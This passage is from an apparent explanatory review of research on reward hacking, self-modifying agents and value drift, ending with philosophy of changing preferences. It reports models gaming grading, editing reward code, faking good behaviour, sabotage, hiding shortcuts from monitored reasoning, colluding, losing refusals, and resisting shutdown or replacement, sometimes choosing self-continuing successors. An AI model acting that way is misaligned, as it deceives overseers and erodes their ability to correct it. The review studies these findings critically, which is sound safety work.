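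The reward model learned to favour the word "AI" itself. When two answers had similar content, it gave the higher score to the one containing "AI" in 77% of pairs. When Hahm and colleagues trained the original model on this reward, the share of its answers containing "AI" rose from 19% to 100%. Generating 16 answers and keeping the one with the highest reward raised the share from 20% to 60% without further training. The same selection method also amplified brand promotion, sexist claims and statements about self-preservation.

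Two further experiments help explain the rise. In the first, Hahm and colleagues selected answers using independent reward models that had no preference for "AI", and the word still became more common because it came with better answers. In the second, they used the skewed preferences to train two models whose answers had no link between the word and quality. The share rose from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other. The comparison is rough because the models differed, but most of the original rise probably came from rewarding quality, and a smaller part from the distorted reward.

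The link also makes the problem hard to fix. Two reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features limited the word "AI" to 59% and 67% of answers, but the models trained with them beat the original only 64% and 70% of the time. With a third design, the word appeared in every answer, and the trained model beat the original more than 90% of the time.

Hahm and colleagues created the link deliberately, and nobody has yet established whether ordinary training produces one strong enough to matter. A weak link may be enough. Choosing the best of 16 answers tripled the share with "AI", from 11% to 33%, even when those answers were only slightly better. The share didn't rise when the two kinds of answer were equally good.

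### From easy gaming to the reward code

None of these models altered the code that computed its reward. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues gave language models the chance to do so. They first trained the models on a series of tasks that made it increasingly easy to score well without doing what the designers wanted. They then put the models in a setting where they could rewrite their own reward function. The models did this in fewer than 1% of trials, without ever having been trained on it. Hahm and colleagues point out that the files the models changed weren't used in any actual training.

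Neither further training on tasks that gave no reward for gaming nor training the models to be harmless eliminated the behaviour. The experiment showed that a model can go from small exploits to tampering with its reward, but not how often this would happen without training designed to encourage it.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic came closer to ordinary conditions by using coding tasks from the company's real training. They first taught a model ways to cheat, through documents or instructions, and then trained it on the tasks. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, fake good behaviour and attempt sabotage, although the coding tasks hadn't rewarded any of this.

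Standard safety training made that model behave well in conversations but not when it used tools to carry out tasks as an agent. Changing the training instructions to present cheating as acceptable worked better. The model still learned to cheat, but it didn't develop the wider misbehaviour. This suggests that what a model learns from a reward depends partly on how the instructions describe the rewarded behaviour.

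In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rate the evidence on reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a reward) as "weakly plausible". The rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, so it doesn't mean that reward hacking is unlikely. It is based on Denison and colleagues' experiment and one other, and the main doubt is whether models would do the same under natural conditions. Uuk and colleagues stopped looking for studies in August 2025, so they didn't rate the Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues. That study addresses only part of the doubt, because the researchers told their model about the cheats in advance.

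Google reports in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) that its commercial model Gemini 4 Argon tried in rare cases during training to game its grading. The model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so.

### Does the model want the reward?

A model that gives itself full marks may be reward seeking, meaning that it does so because it predicts the marks will bring reward. It may instead be showing reinforced behaviour, meaning that training made high marks more probable without the model predicting or pursuing anything. The two can look identical during training because the same outputs earn the reward.

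Suppose someone told Africa and Ting's models that low grades would now earn the reward. A reward seeker that believed this would start writing low grades at once, while a model with a reinforced habit would probably keep writing high grades until further training removed the habit. Africa and Ting didn't run such a test, so their results fit either reward seeking or habit.

Reinforcement alone can explain most of these results. Ding's equations produce a collapse without any planning, and Hahm and colleagues point out that their effect doesn't require a model to know that it is in training. The model that gave one answer to every question could have learned to do so without working out that this would maximise its reward, as long as each update made agreement a little more likely.

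Denison and colleagues' result is harder to explain as a repeated habit, because the models had never been rewarded for editing their reward function. Something more general must have carried over from the earlier tasks, perhaps a tendency to pursue reward by any available means or a looser habit of exploiting flaws in a task. The low rate of such edits suggests that this tendency was weak or that few situations triggered it.

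The wider misbehaviour in Anthropic's study doesn't fit reward seeking very well either. A model that cared only about its reward would have little reason to help malicious users when that earned it nothing. Training seems to have changed the model's behaviour more broadly than a single habit or aim would suggest.

The difference matters for prevention. If training has reinforced a habit of inflating one grade, keeping that grade out of the reward should stop training from strengthening the habit. But a model that seeks reward might look for another way to influence it, including one that developers hadn't thought to block.

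Reading a model's written reasoning may not be enough to tell the two apart, because training can change that reasoning too. Dragan and Popa describe a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. The number of shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

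## What happens to a language model's values when it rewrites its own instructions?

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six language models rewrite their own system prompts (the instructions a model reads before each conversation) and recorded what the models wrote and when they stopped.

Each model started with an empty prompt. In each round it read the current prompt, drafted a new one and tested it in conversations with a copy of itself. It could then adopt the draft, discard it or declare that no further change would help. It couldn't change its weights or any hidden instructions from its developer.

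The models, all from 2024 and 2025, were Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Grok-4 and Gemini-3 Pro. Each model had three runs under each of three instructions, for 54 runs in all. Under "freedom" the model had no assigned goal. Under "happiness" it had to make itself happier, and under "improvement" it had to make itself better, in whatever sense it chose. A run normally lasted at most 20 rounds.

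Stroganov counts a run as converged if the model declares that it has finished, but a prompt can stop changing substantially without that declaration. In a late round of one improvement run, Grok-4 added only the words "health literacy" to a list and called the result "a genuine step forward". The run doesn't count as converged because Grok-4 never declared that it had finished.

### Why models with no goal stopped most often

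| Instruction | Runs that stopped, all six models | Runs that stopped, without the two Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | 15 of 18 | 9 of 12 |
| Happiness | 9 of 18 | 3 of 12 |
| Improvement | 7 of 18 | 1 of 12 |

The Claude models stopped in every run, usually within a few rounds, so the instruction made a difference only for the other four models. Each model had three runs per instruction, so one different result would change its rate by a third, but the overall pattern is fairly clear.

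The likely reason is that "better" and "happier" have no end point. When GPT-5.1 tried to make itself happier, it kept writing itself new permissions, such as "It is okay to plainly like how you work", and one of its prompts grew to 2,813 words. In the freedom condition, the models mostly wrote down values they already had and were left with little to do. Stroganov suggests that they took free choice as permission to be themselves rather than to transform themselves. A more mundane explanation is that freedom was the only condition that didn't set a task, and its instruction explicitly allowed a model to do nothing. The other two instructions also allowed stopping, but they asked for a change first.

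Models that judged their own drafts more strictly were also more likely to stop revising. Claude Opus rejected 72% of its drafts, while GPT-4o rejected 4%. Stroganov let one of GPT-4o's improvement runs continue to 101 versions, and the model still didn't stop.

Gemini cycled between personas. In one happiness run, it became "the Weaver", rejected that persona for "the Gardener" because a tapestry doesn't grow, and later returned to both. The naive person in the theory of chosen preferences can't cycle like this, because each change makes her more satisfied. Gemini approved of each new persona when it adopted it, but those approvals can't all have come from one consistent scale of satisfaction.

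### The values they wrote down

To compare values, Stroganov used a language model to split the first and last prompts of each run into separate statements and label the value in each. Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared in at least five of the nine runs of every model. Helpfulness fell just short of that, appearing in four of GPT-4o's nine runs. A search of all 134 prompts from the freedom runs found no words about domination, manipulation or seeking power.

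The first version already contained these values. Later rounds changed the wording a lot, and in 22 of the 54 runs a prompt lacked at least one of four basic values (honesty, helpfulness, safety and admitting uncertainty) that an earlier version had contained. Sometimes this happened only because the prompt had been shortened. One Claude Sonnet prompt shrank from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together."

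The stability probably comes from the weights. Stroganov asked five of the models about their values without any self-editing, and each model's final prompts were closer to its own answers than to any other model's. The same weights produced every version, so it isn't surprising that the same values recurred. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect values to last when the weights change.

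The experiment also measured the content of the prompts, not how the models behaved. A model can mislead people even when its prompt includes praise for honesty, and the experiment didn't test for that. The closest it came to testing behaviour was a blind comparison of answers written under a prompt and under its replacement. The same model, running on the older prompt, judged the answers, and a verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the order of the two answers was reversed.

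| Model | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 20 |

GPT-4o had described its changes as major advances, but by its own earlier standard none of the 20 made a detectable difference. GPT-5.1's prompts got longer and its answers more often got worse. Even a first prompt beat having no prompt in only 9 of 16 comparisons. A model can evidently rewrite its instructions dozens of times with complete confidence and make its answers no better, or somewhat worse. But the judge looked for the better answer to an ordinary question, so the comparison can't detect whether a model has become slightly less honest or less careful with people's secrets.

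### Coding agents that revise their own values

Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, measured one consequence of self-edited values, though it was a score rather than moral conduct. They gave a coding agent, Claude Opus 5, a short list of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of what people care about, and had it improve a program over 15 sessions. Openness to change, for example, meant preferring bold changes to safe tweaks, and conservation meant the opposite.

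In the main experiment, the agent couldn't change its values, because the researchers restored the original text before each session. Across six tasks, openness values led to higher scores than having no values, and conservation values led to lower ones. In a follow-up on a single programming-contest problem, the agent could rewrite its values in every session and carry the new version forward. The researchers ran the follow-up ten times for each starting list of values.

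| Starting values | Average score, values fixed | Average score, values self-edited |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| Self-transcendence | 559,474 | 548,128 |
| Self-enhancement | 546,739 | 540,794 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |

The gap between the best and worst averages shrank from about 60,400 points to about 20,400. Only the fall for openness and the rise for conservation were statistically significant.

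The agents' scores converged, but their values may not have. In a preliminary reading of the edited lists, Liang and colleagues found that they had grown to several times their original length and that most had become highly specific to the task, which was to draw a polygon. The agents may have come to hold similar values, or each list may have kept its original lines but gained so much advice about polygons that those lines no longer made much difference. One could test this by giving the edited lists to new agents on an unrelated task. If the old differences reappeared, the original values would have survived the editing.

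The results count against two simple ideas about where self-edited values go. Openness lost almost 15,000 points, which should not have happened if the agents had merely drifted towards whatever scored best. Conservation's score moved the most, whereas one would expect it to move least if a cautious outlook protected itself from change.

### Drift without an attacker

Other researchers have found that agents become less safe as they learn from their own work. This is a form of value drift, a change in an agent's values over time that nobody chose as a whole. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call the harmful cases "misevolution" and look for them in an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow.

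The first of these changes the weights. Shao and colleagues tested one such system, Absolute-Zero, which invents coding problems for itself and trains on its attempts to solve them. Nothing in that training rewards the model for refusing a dangerous request, so nothing stops an update from weakening its refusals. Safety declined in every model they checked after this kind of self-training, falling gradually over 200 training steps. The change was more visible in an agent that learned to operate a computer from its own failures. It refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites before the training, but did neither afterwards.

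An agent's memory can have a similar effect with the weights unchanged. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds fixing ordinary software bugs and summarising the strategies that had worked. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With its notes available, it refused 54.4%, successfully wrote the harmful code in 20.6% of cases, and did neither in the remaining 25%. Shao and colleagues compared having notes with having none, so part of the drop in refusals may come from reading a lot of coding material just before the request, whatever its content.

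An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from its memory about what users want. A customer-service agent that remembers getting good ratings when conversations ended in a refund may start offering refunds to people who haven't asked for one. In 40 such cases, with histories written by researchers, several leading models followed the pattern that had succeeded before, against the interests of the user or the business, more than 60% of the time. In one case, an agent that had learned that calm reassurance pleases patients recommended deep breathing to someone who had been shot.

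When agents write their own tools, the danger comes from reuse. An agent writes a small program for one job, where a shortcut does no harm, and then uses it on private data, where the same shortcut can be unsafe. Agents built on leading models created and reused tools with possible vulnerabilities in more than 76% of cases. They also failed to reject malicious tools from the internet about 93% of the time, but that result doesn't show drift without an attacker, because someone else had supplied the malicious code.

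Shao and colleagues tested a program that searches for better workflows, the arrangements of steps or agents that handle a task, by trying them and keeping those that score well. A step that checks for danger can slow the work down without raising the score, so nothing in this kind of search favors keeping it. They report that misevolution occurred here too.

### What a few easy successes can do

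In *Alignment Tipping Process* (2026), Han, Xiong and colleagues isolated the effect of remembered rewards. In their first experiment, a model solved mathematics problems either by running code, with a penalty of 0.7, or by reasoning alone, with a penalty of 0.2. A correct answer earned a reward of 1.2 on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one.

On an easy problem that the model will get right either way, it receives a reward of 1.0 for reasoning alone and 0.5 for running code. On a hard problem, running code is worth the 0.5 penalty if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than ten percentage points. So the best policy may well be to run code only on hard problems. But the model's record of past rewards covered only easy problems.

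The researchers then tested the models on hard problems. Two of the models had received extra training to use the tool, one with rewards and the other with pairs of better and worse answers.

| Model | Tool use on hard problems, no record | Tool use after five easy problems | Accuracy, no record | Accuracy after five easy problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45% | 25% | 55% | 50% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained by rewards | 57% | 17% | 59% | 45% |
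| Qwen3-4B, trained on pairs | 59% | 29% | 62% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 59% | 47% | 33% | 26% |

Five easy problems were enough to undo the effect of the extra training. The weights did not change, so deleting the record should restore the old behaviour. Han and colleagues call the change a loss of alignment. That is a strong term for a model running code less often, which looks more like a bad working habit than a change of values.

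The second experiment is closer to a moral choice. Eight agents each decided whether to collude. Each colluder's capital grew by 20% if enough agents colluded and shrank by 20% if too few did. An agent that stayed out kept what it had. An agent can therefore expect to gain by colluding if it thinks enough others are more likely than not to join in.

Where success needed four colluders, training against collusion had cut the first-round rate from 77% to as little as 36%. Over the three rounds, though, collusion rose when the threshold was two or four agents. When it was six or eight, early attempts failed and collusion fell, often to almost nothing. As in the habit model where both abstention and heavy use are stable, early chance events could decide where the group ended up. In one run five agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. (What counted as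 colluding in that run was sharing information, which isn't obviously wrong.)

Training doesn't always wear off like this. In a third experiment, each agent was assigned to bargain for either a higher or a lower number. Untrained models abandoned their assigned side more often as the rounds went on, and GPT-4.1, which kept to its side at first, tended to stop doing so from about the third round. The models that Han and colleagues had trained to stick to their roles did so through all six rounds.

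### Comparing an agent with its unchanged twin

When an agent that has learned from experience fails a safety test, it might have failed without that learning too. To check, *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) ran every test twice, once with an agent that had been updating itself and once with an otherwise identical agent that had not. The agents were personal assistants with access to a fictional person's email, calendar, finances and health records. They worked through ordinary tasks and received feedback. Each self-updating agent could edit its standing instructions, the way it handled memory, or its tools, but only one of the three.

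The updated assistants completed 47% of the later tasks, compared with 36% for the unchanged ones. But they failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while the unchanged assistants failed none.

Those last two figures need care because of how the tests were selected. The researchers started with tests that the unchanged agent had passed. A program then reworded each one up to five times, searching for a version that the updated agent would fail and the unchanged one would pass. The zero is therefore partly a result of this selection. Across all 3,435 versions tried, the updated agents failed 1,105 times (32%) and the unchanged ones 833 times (24%). These rates are a better guide to the size of the effect, though the search also influenced which versions were tried. A real assistant might drift less or take longer to drift.

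A useful lesson can turn into a harmful one when an assistant updates itself. An assistant that earns approval for combining details from several sources may write itself a rule to do so in "all future" tasks, and then put private information in a message to an employer. Assistants that updated their memory tended to keep a fact but lose the circumstances in which it applied. One assistant had a tool that hid sensitive details by default, and rewrote it to hide them only when asked. Assistants that edited their tools failed most often, in 56% of tests, compared with 39% for those that edited their instructions and 37% for those that edited their memory.

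A flaw in a tool is also harder to spot in advance. Das and colleagues built a monitor that read the reasoning of one of the models, Kimi K2.5, and it caught about 90% of the harmful outputs that followed changes to instructions or memory. It caught 55% of those that followed changes to tools, because the reasoning can look harmless when the damage happens inside the tool.

### Restoring the old instructions

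Restoring an agent's original instructions after they have drifted doesn't undo what the agent has stored elsewhere in the meantime. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) reports this result from a small pilot with GPT-4.1-mini. The agent's original self-description called for careful answers that admit uncertainty. Tallam replaced it with one that called for quick, decisive answers, let the agent store memories of users who liked speed and confidence, and then restored the original.

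Another model scored the agent's answers to five risky business decisions for how strongly they showed the decisive style. The average was 2.0 with the original description and no memories, 7.0 with the new description, and 5.4 after the restoration. About two-thirds of the shift (3.4 of 5.0 points) therefore remained, which someone reading only the self-description would have missed.

The pilot doesn't establish that the edited description caused the lasting change. Tallam didn't test an agent that kept the careful description and met the same impatient users. If their preferences alone would have moved its score to 5.4, the temporary edit made no difference. The exact fraction is also unreliable, because the pilot used only five tasks and one family of models. Whatever the cause, restoring one file didn't restore the behaviour.

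### A model that has learned what it is

Self-editing sometimes changed how the models described themselves. In one of Stroganov's happiness runs, Grok-4 renamed itself "Lumen", and GPT-4o's happiness prompts stopped mentioning that it was an AI. *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) shows that such descriptions can affect what a model says about being modified.

Researchers trained five open models on 1,200 short dialogues each, in which the model explained what the word "I" referred to and when this "I" would cease to exist. Depending on the version, "I" meant the model's weights, the running process, the whole family of related models, the model's goal or its preferences. The dialogues contained no wishes, value judgements or plans, and an independent model checked every one.

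The researchers then asked each model whether it would approve a change that ended one of these things and left the others alone. The change would not affect how well any work got done. In other scenarios, they proposed shutting the model down and giving its work either to an identical copy or to an unrelated system.

| What the model had learned that it was | Increase in refusals to end that thing | Accepts replacement by an identical copy | Accepts replacement by an unrelated system |
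|---|---|---|---|
| No such training | | 47% | 58% |
| Its weights | 45 points | 74% | 18% |
| The running process | 52 points | 11% | 5% |
| Its model family | 27 points | 74% | 28% |
| Its goal | 8 points | 95% | 52% |
| Its preferences | 24 points | 84% | 13% |

Refusals fell in 14 of the 20 combinations in which the change threatened something other than the model's "I", so the models didn't become more resistant to change in general.

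Three results count against goal preservation as the explanation for this behavior. An agent that was preserving its goal should care most about that goal, and about its weights only as a means to it. Yet the models that identified with their weights refused to give them up even when their goal would stay in place and their successor would perform just as well. Those that identified with their family became at least 17 points more willing to have their goal replaced. Learning that "I" meant the goal produced the smallest rise in refusals, although this may be because the untrained models already refused such changes often.

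Imitation explains this pattern better. Language models learn from many texts in which someone facing the end of their existence tries to prevent it. Hao and Ho gave the models a new account of what would count as the end, and the models may have continued the story as such stories usually go, with the character trying to prevent it. That would also explain why they accepted replacement by a copy, because a character who believes "I am my weights" has no reason to fear a shutdown if the same weights keep running elsewhere.

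A model's behavior can be consistent and have real effects even if it is an imitation. When researchers asked models to configure a more capable successor, the untrained models chose one that followed the operator 96% of the time. The models that identified with their goal chose such a successor only 46% of the time, and 44% of the time they chose to make the successor a continuation of themselves. If an agent with real control over training acted on such an answer, it would hardly matter to the operator whether the agent was preserving its goal or playing a part.

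So far these are only answers to multiple-choice questions. A better test would give the model a task and make resistance interfere with its goal. For instance, the model could protect its weights only by giving up some progress. An agent that was preserving its goal would leave its weights unprotected. It would also be useful to know whether a model that rewrites its own self-description, as Grok-4 and GPT-4o did, becomes less willing to accept correction. Hao and Ho installed their descriptions by changing the weights, and an edited prompt may have a weaker effect.

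### Why some experiments find stability and others decline

| Experiment | What could change | What decided which changes lasted | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroganov | System prompt | The model's own judgement | Values stated in the prompt |
| Liang and colleagues | List of values | The agent's own judgement, while pursuing a score | Score on one task |
| Shao and colleagues | Weights, memory, tools, workflow | Mostly success at tasks | Refusals and other safety behaviour |
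| Han and colleagues | Record of past rewards | Nothing, since the record kept every result | Tool use, collusion, loyalty to a role |
| Das and colleagues | Instructions, memory, tools | Feedback on tasks | Safety of later actions |

The reassuring result comes from the experiment that had no outside reward, allowed only the prompt to change, and measured only words. The worrying results are about behaviour, and most come from agents that learned from success at some task. Because the experiments differ in several ways at once, we can't tell which difference matters by comparing their headline results.

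Comparisons within single experiments are more helpful, and they suggest that all three differences matter. Pressure matters, since Han and colleagues' agents colluded more when early attempts succeeded and less when they failed, with everything else the same. What the agent can edit matters too, since changes to tools led to more failures in Das and colleagues' tests than changes to instructions or memory. An agent's words can also differ from its behaviour. Tallam's agent continued to give hasty answers after its careful self-description was restored.

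Researchers could next combine the two approaches by putting the prompts from Stroganov's 101-version run through safety tests like those of Das and colleagues, to see whether a model that still writes about honesty still behaves honestly. They could also ask the assistants that leaked private information what they value. If those assistants still name privacy, an agent's stated values would be a poor guide to whether it has drifted.

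## Should a change of preferences be judged by the earlier self, the later self or neither?

Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, describes a philosopher who can take a teaching post in Oxford or become a professional folk fiddler in Sweden. He will come to prefer whichever life he chooses. Suppose he teaches for ten years and then moves to Sweden. The move made his life worse by the preferences he had in Oxford, but better by the ones he has in Sweden. If he went back and got used to teaching again, he would once more think moving to Sweden had been a mistake.

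Bykvist thinks that in some cases the earlier and later selves would stop disagreeing if the person knew enough about both lives. A bachelor may want to marry only on condition that he will still want to be married afterwards. If he learns that he won't, he will no longer want to marry. But other wants have no such condition. Someone who wants to be honest wants it even for a future in which he has become dishonest and no longer cares. People with different characters can know all the same facts and still want different things.

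### Letting the earlier preferences decide

A person deciding whether to change has only her present preferences to decide with. Yoaav Isaacs, in *The Problems of Transformative Experience* (2020), therefore argues that she should maximise expected utility according to her present beliefs and values, as the realistic agent does in the theory of self-modification. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, rejects this rule but sees its appeal. It is hard to say in what sense someone values a thing if she would give up that value whenever another were easier to satisfy.

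Two of his examples suggest that the rule suits ideals better than pleasures. Fernando wants to sign a binding agreement to give 10% of his pension to effective charities, though he expects that once he retires he will prefer to leave the money to his children. Erik can pay an extra £50 into his pension this month in return for a trip to a theme park when he is ninety. He would love the trip now but probably won't enjoy it then. Fernando has a reason to sign if he thinks the charities matter whatever he later feels, but Erik would be foolish to pay, because his wish for the trip presumably depends on his still liking roller coasters.

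The rule of judging by the earlier self has more trouble with education. Suppose a boy of eight prefers cartoons to novels, and school gives him a love of novels. At thirty he spends his evenings reading them, which is a waste by the tastes he had at eight. One could reply that the boy also wanted to grow up and learn things, but then school was an improvement only because he happened to want that. The rule would also count it as a loss if he later gave up novels for cartoons, so we can't use it to decide which taste is better.

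### Letting the later preferences decide

The later self has to live with the result and knows from experience what the new life is like. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein use a test of this kind for "nudges", which steer people's choices without removing any options. They ask whether people would approve of the nudge afterwards if they were fully informed and free of bias (Pettigrew, 2023, *Nudging for changing selves*).

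The test can give the wrong result if the nudge changes what people value. Suppose a government nudges a man who prefers a child-free life into adopting. He grows to love the child and is glad about the nudge, so the nudge passes the test. But the government steered him towards a goal he didn't have and relied on him acquiring it later.

If the later self is the judge, a pill that made people content with anything would always pass. Someone could take it, lose her friends, her work and her freedom, and still be glad she had taken it. The hedonistic chess program makes the same mistake when it sets its utility to 1, because it judges the change by the utility it will have afterward.

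Pettigrew describes Deborah, who has a virus that would give any child she conceives now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at about forty. If she waits three months, the risk will be gone. But if she conceives now, she will love that particular child and prefer having it to any other, so she will be glad she didn't wait. He argues that this gladness is irrelevant because it depends on preferences that her own choice gave her, and that she should instead compare how she would rate each life while living it. If she waited, she would presumably love the healthy child just as much.

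Every option can also turn out to be wrong when judged by the preferences the agent will have after choosing it. Another of his characters, Cheragh, is considering writing a novel. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise so much that she will wish she hadn't. If she doesn't, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had.

### Weighing all the selves together

Pettigrew's own answer is to let every self count. He compares a person to a corporation made up of past, present and future selves, with the present self as its chief executive. Each self has a "local" utility, which is how highly it rates a whole possible life. The present self should decide by a weighted average of these:

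Utility of a life = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Here u₁ to uₙ are the ratings that the selves in that life would give it, and the weights w₁ to wₙ add up to 1. If she is unsure how things will turn out, she averages over the possibilities using her present beliefs.

Pettigrew applies this to two people who are deciding whether to adopt a child. Each will keep his present ratings if he doesn't adopt.

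| Person and time | Rating of a child-free life | Rating of life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy parent, before adopting | 12 | 8 |
| Happy parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, before adopting | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

Suppose each man gives his present self three times as much weight as his future self. For the first man, adopting is worth ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38 and staying child-free is worth 12, so he should adopt even though he would now rather not. For the second man, adopting is worth ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99 and staying child-free is worth 120, so he should not adopt. He would prefer being a parent both before and after adopting, but parenthood would make him rate his life as a whole much lower.

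The weights come partly from obligations. A person owes some weight to each of her other selves, because she is choosing for all of them. She may owe more to a past self that made sacrifices for her, or to a future self that the decision affects heavily. But she may ignore a self whose values she finds morally abhorrent, as a vegetarian might ignore his meat-eating past self. Beyond these duties, she is free to favour selves that share more of her memories, beliefs and values, or to weight all of them about equally.

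Bernheim and colleagues use a similar sum for the lawyer who can choose her outlook, with λ as the weight on her present outlook. But they treat λ as a trait that helps predict what people do, whereas Pettigrew's weights depend partly on what a person owes her other selves. His sum can also include her past selves.

A very high rating by a future self can outweigh nearly everything else. The first man should adopt unless he gives his present self more than about 97% of the weight. If a pill would make him rate his life at 1,000, and he now rates the drugged life at 0, he should take it even if he gives his future self only 2% of the weight. He could reduce that weight further because the drugged self seems alien to him, but he should still give it some weight, since its values need not be abhorrent. The calculation also assumes that the parent's 128 and the child-free man's 12 are on the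 same scale, and Pettigrew spends a whole chapter defending such comparisons.

The weights can also change. Suppose the first man would rate parenthood at 20 after adopting instead of 128. Before adopting, he would value it at ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 20 = 11, which is less than 12, so he would refuse. If he adopted anyway and then gave three-quarters of the weight to his new self, he would value it at 17 and approve. Pettigrew replies that someone who chooses on behalf of others need not use the weights they would have chosen. That is a fair answer for a man who has to decide now, but it is less helpful to an outsider judging whether the change was for the better, who has no reason to prefer the weights from either time. Pettigrew accepts a nudge only if the weighted sum is in its favour both before and after, so a nudge to adopt would fail here.

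### Asking each self about its own life

Bykvist would judge each possible life only by how the person would rate it if he lived it. In one version of the career choice, the philosopher would rate his life 0 (indifference) if he taught and 8 if he played the fiddle. So fiddling is better for him, and this remains true whichever life he chooses. Bykvist thought Bricker's *Prudence* (1980) seemed to suggest a similar principle.

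This means that a life can be better for someone even if he would always prefer the other one. Suppose the ratings are as follows:

| Life he leads | His rating of teaching | His rating of fiddling |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | 0 | −2 |
| Fiddling | 8 | 6 |

He would prefer the teacher's life whichever of the two he led, but he would like his life as a fiddler and be indifferent to his life as a teacher. Two natural principles therefore conflict. The first is that a life is good for a person if he likes it when he leads it. The second is that one life is better than another if he would prefer it whichever of the two he led. Bykvist keeps the first and gives up the second.

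He has another reason to give up the second principle. Suppose there are three possible lives, and the person would rank them differently in each:

- In life 1, he ranks them 3, 1, 2.
- In life 2, he ranks them 1, 2, 3.
- In life 3, he ranks them 2, 3, 1.

In both life 1 and life 2, he prefers life 1 to life 2, so the principle implies that life 1 is better. By the same reasoning, life 2 is better than life 3, and life 3 is better than life 1. The principle therefore produces a circular ranking, even though each of his own rankings is consistent.

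Bykvist's rule gives the same verdicts as Pettigrew's on both adoption cases. But Bykvist's model assumes that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout each life, which leaves out the self who existed before the choice. Pettigrew's example of Aneri shows why that omission matters. Her present values suit a job in conservation fairly well. If she joined the police, her values would change, and she would end up very slightly more satisfied. Under a rule that counts only how well each life fits the values she would have in it, she should join the police. Pettigrew thinks such a rule gives too little weight to her present values.

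Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, makes a related objection to a later paper in which Bykvist applies his idea to different periods of one life. In one of her examples, a young person values owning a watch at 10 and the prospect of owning a ring in old age at −5. In old age, she values owning the ring at 7 and having owned the watch at −3. Bykvist's rule gives 10 for youth and 7 for old age, ignoring both negative values. Moreno thinks we should distinguish how well off the person is in youth from how good that period is for her. The first depends on everything she cares about then, which gives 10 − 5 = 5. The second depends on what she thinks of that period at every age, which gives 10 − 3 = 7.

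Moreno suggests that Bykvist's rule appeals to us because we often don't care how our later selves live. Someone who loves grapes now doesn't mind whether she will have any at eighty, when she will dislike them. But Fernando cares what happens to his pension, and leaving out the earlier preference is harder to justify for people like him.

### Choices whose outcome one cannot imagine

Both Pettigrew's sum and Bykvist's comparison require an estimate of how a person would rate a life she has never led. L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that such an estimate is sometimes impossible. Some experiences teach people something they can't learn any other way, such as how durian tastes, and some change their core preferences. Paul thinks having a first child does both. People usually value an option by imagining living with it. Nobody can do this for parenthood beforehand, so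 Paul concludes that a prospective parent can't work out its expected utility. Statistics about other parents are too coarse to predict how a particular person will find parenthood, and in Paul's view a choice based on them would not be authentic.

Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa reply in *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015) that a person can learn how good an experience is without knowing what it is like. Someone who has never broken a leg, for example, has good reason to avoid breaking one. Pettigrew treats the unknown rating as one more uncertainty. If 40% of parents similar to a woman rate parenthood at 2 and 60% at 4, she can expect a rating of 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.2. This calculation requires a common scale for different people's ratings, which Isaacs denies we have.

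She may not need to know the rating. Kevin Reuter and Michael Messerli (2018), in *Transformative Decisions*, let people choose by several criteria at once. Suppose her partner's wishes (40% of the weight) favour a child, her finances (35%) are neutral, and what parenthood feels like (25%) is unknown. Without the unknown part, having a child scores 0.4 + 0.175 = 0.575. Even if the experience counted entirely against it, not having a child would score only 0.175 + 0.25 = 0.425. In their survey, people typically gave the experience a low enough weight for the other criteria to settle the choice. Paul and two colleagues replied in 2021 that people may give it little weight because they find it hard to evaluate.

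Evidence on people's predictions also raises doubts about Paul's argument. Mathony and Messerli found that people mispredict their happiness about as often for transformative experiences as for others. This could mean that parenthood is not especially hard to predict, or that people predict all these experiences poorly.

Paul proposes that people should choose by whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become. This requires no forecast. But a woman can't use it afterwards to judge whether she chose well, because she makes the discovery either way, whether parenthood delights her or makes her miserable.

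### Preferences about preferences

In *Big Decisions* (2006), Edna Ullmann-Margalit suggests that a person facing a life-changing choice ask which preferences she would prefer to have. Harry Frankfurt had earlier described a drug addict who wants the drug but wants not to want it. Intuitively, his wish not to want the drug represents him better than his desire for it. The woman with the brain stimulator may have been in a similar position when she begged for limits on her access to it.

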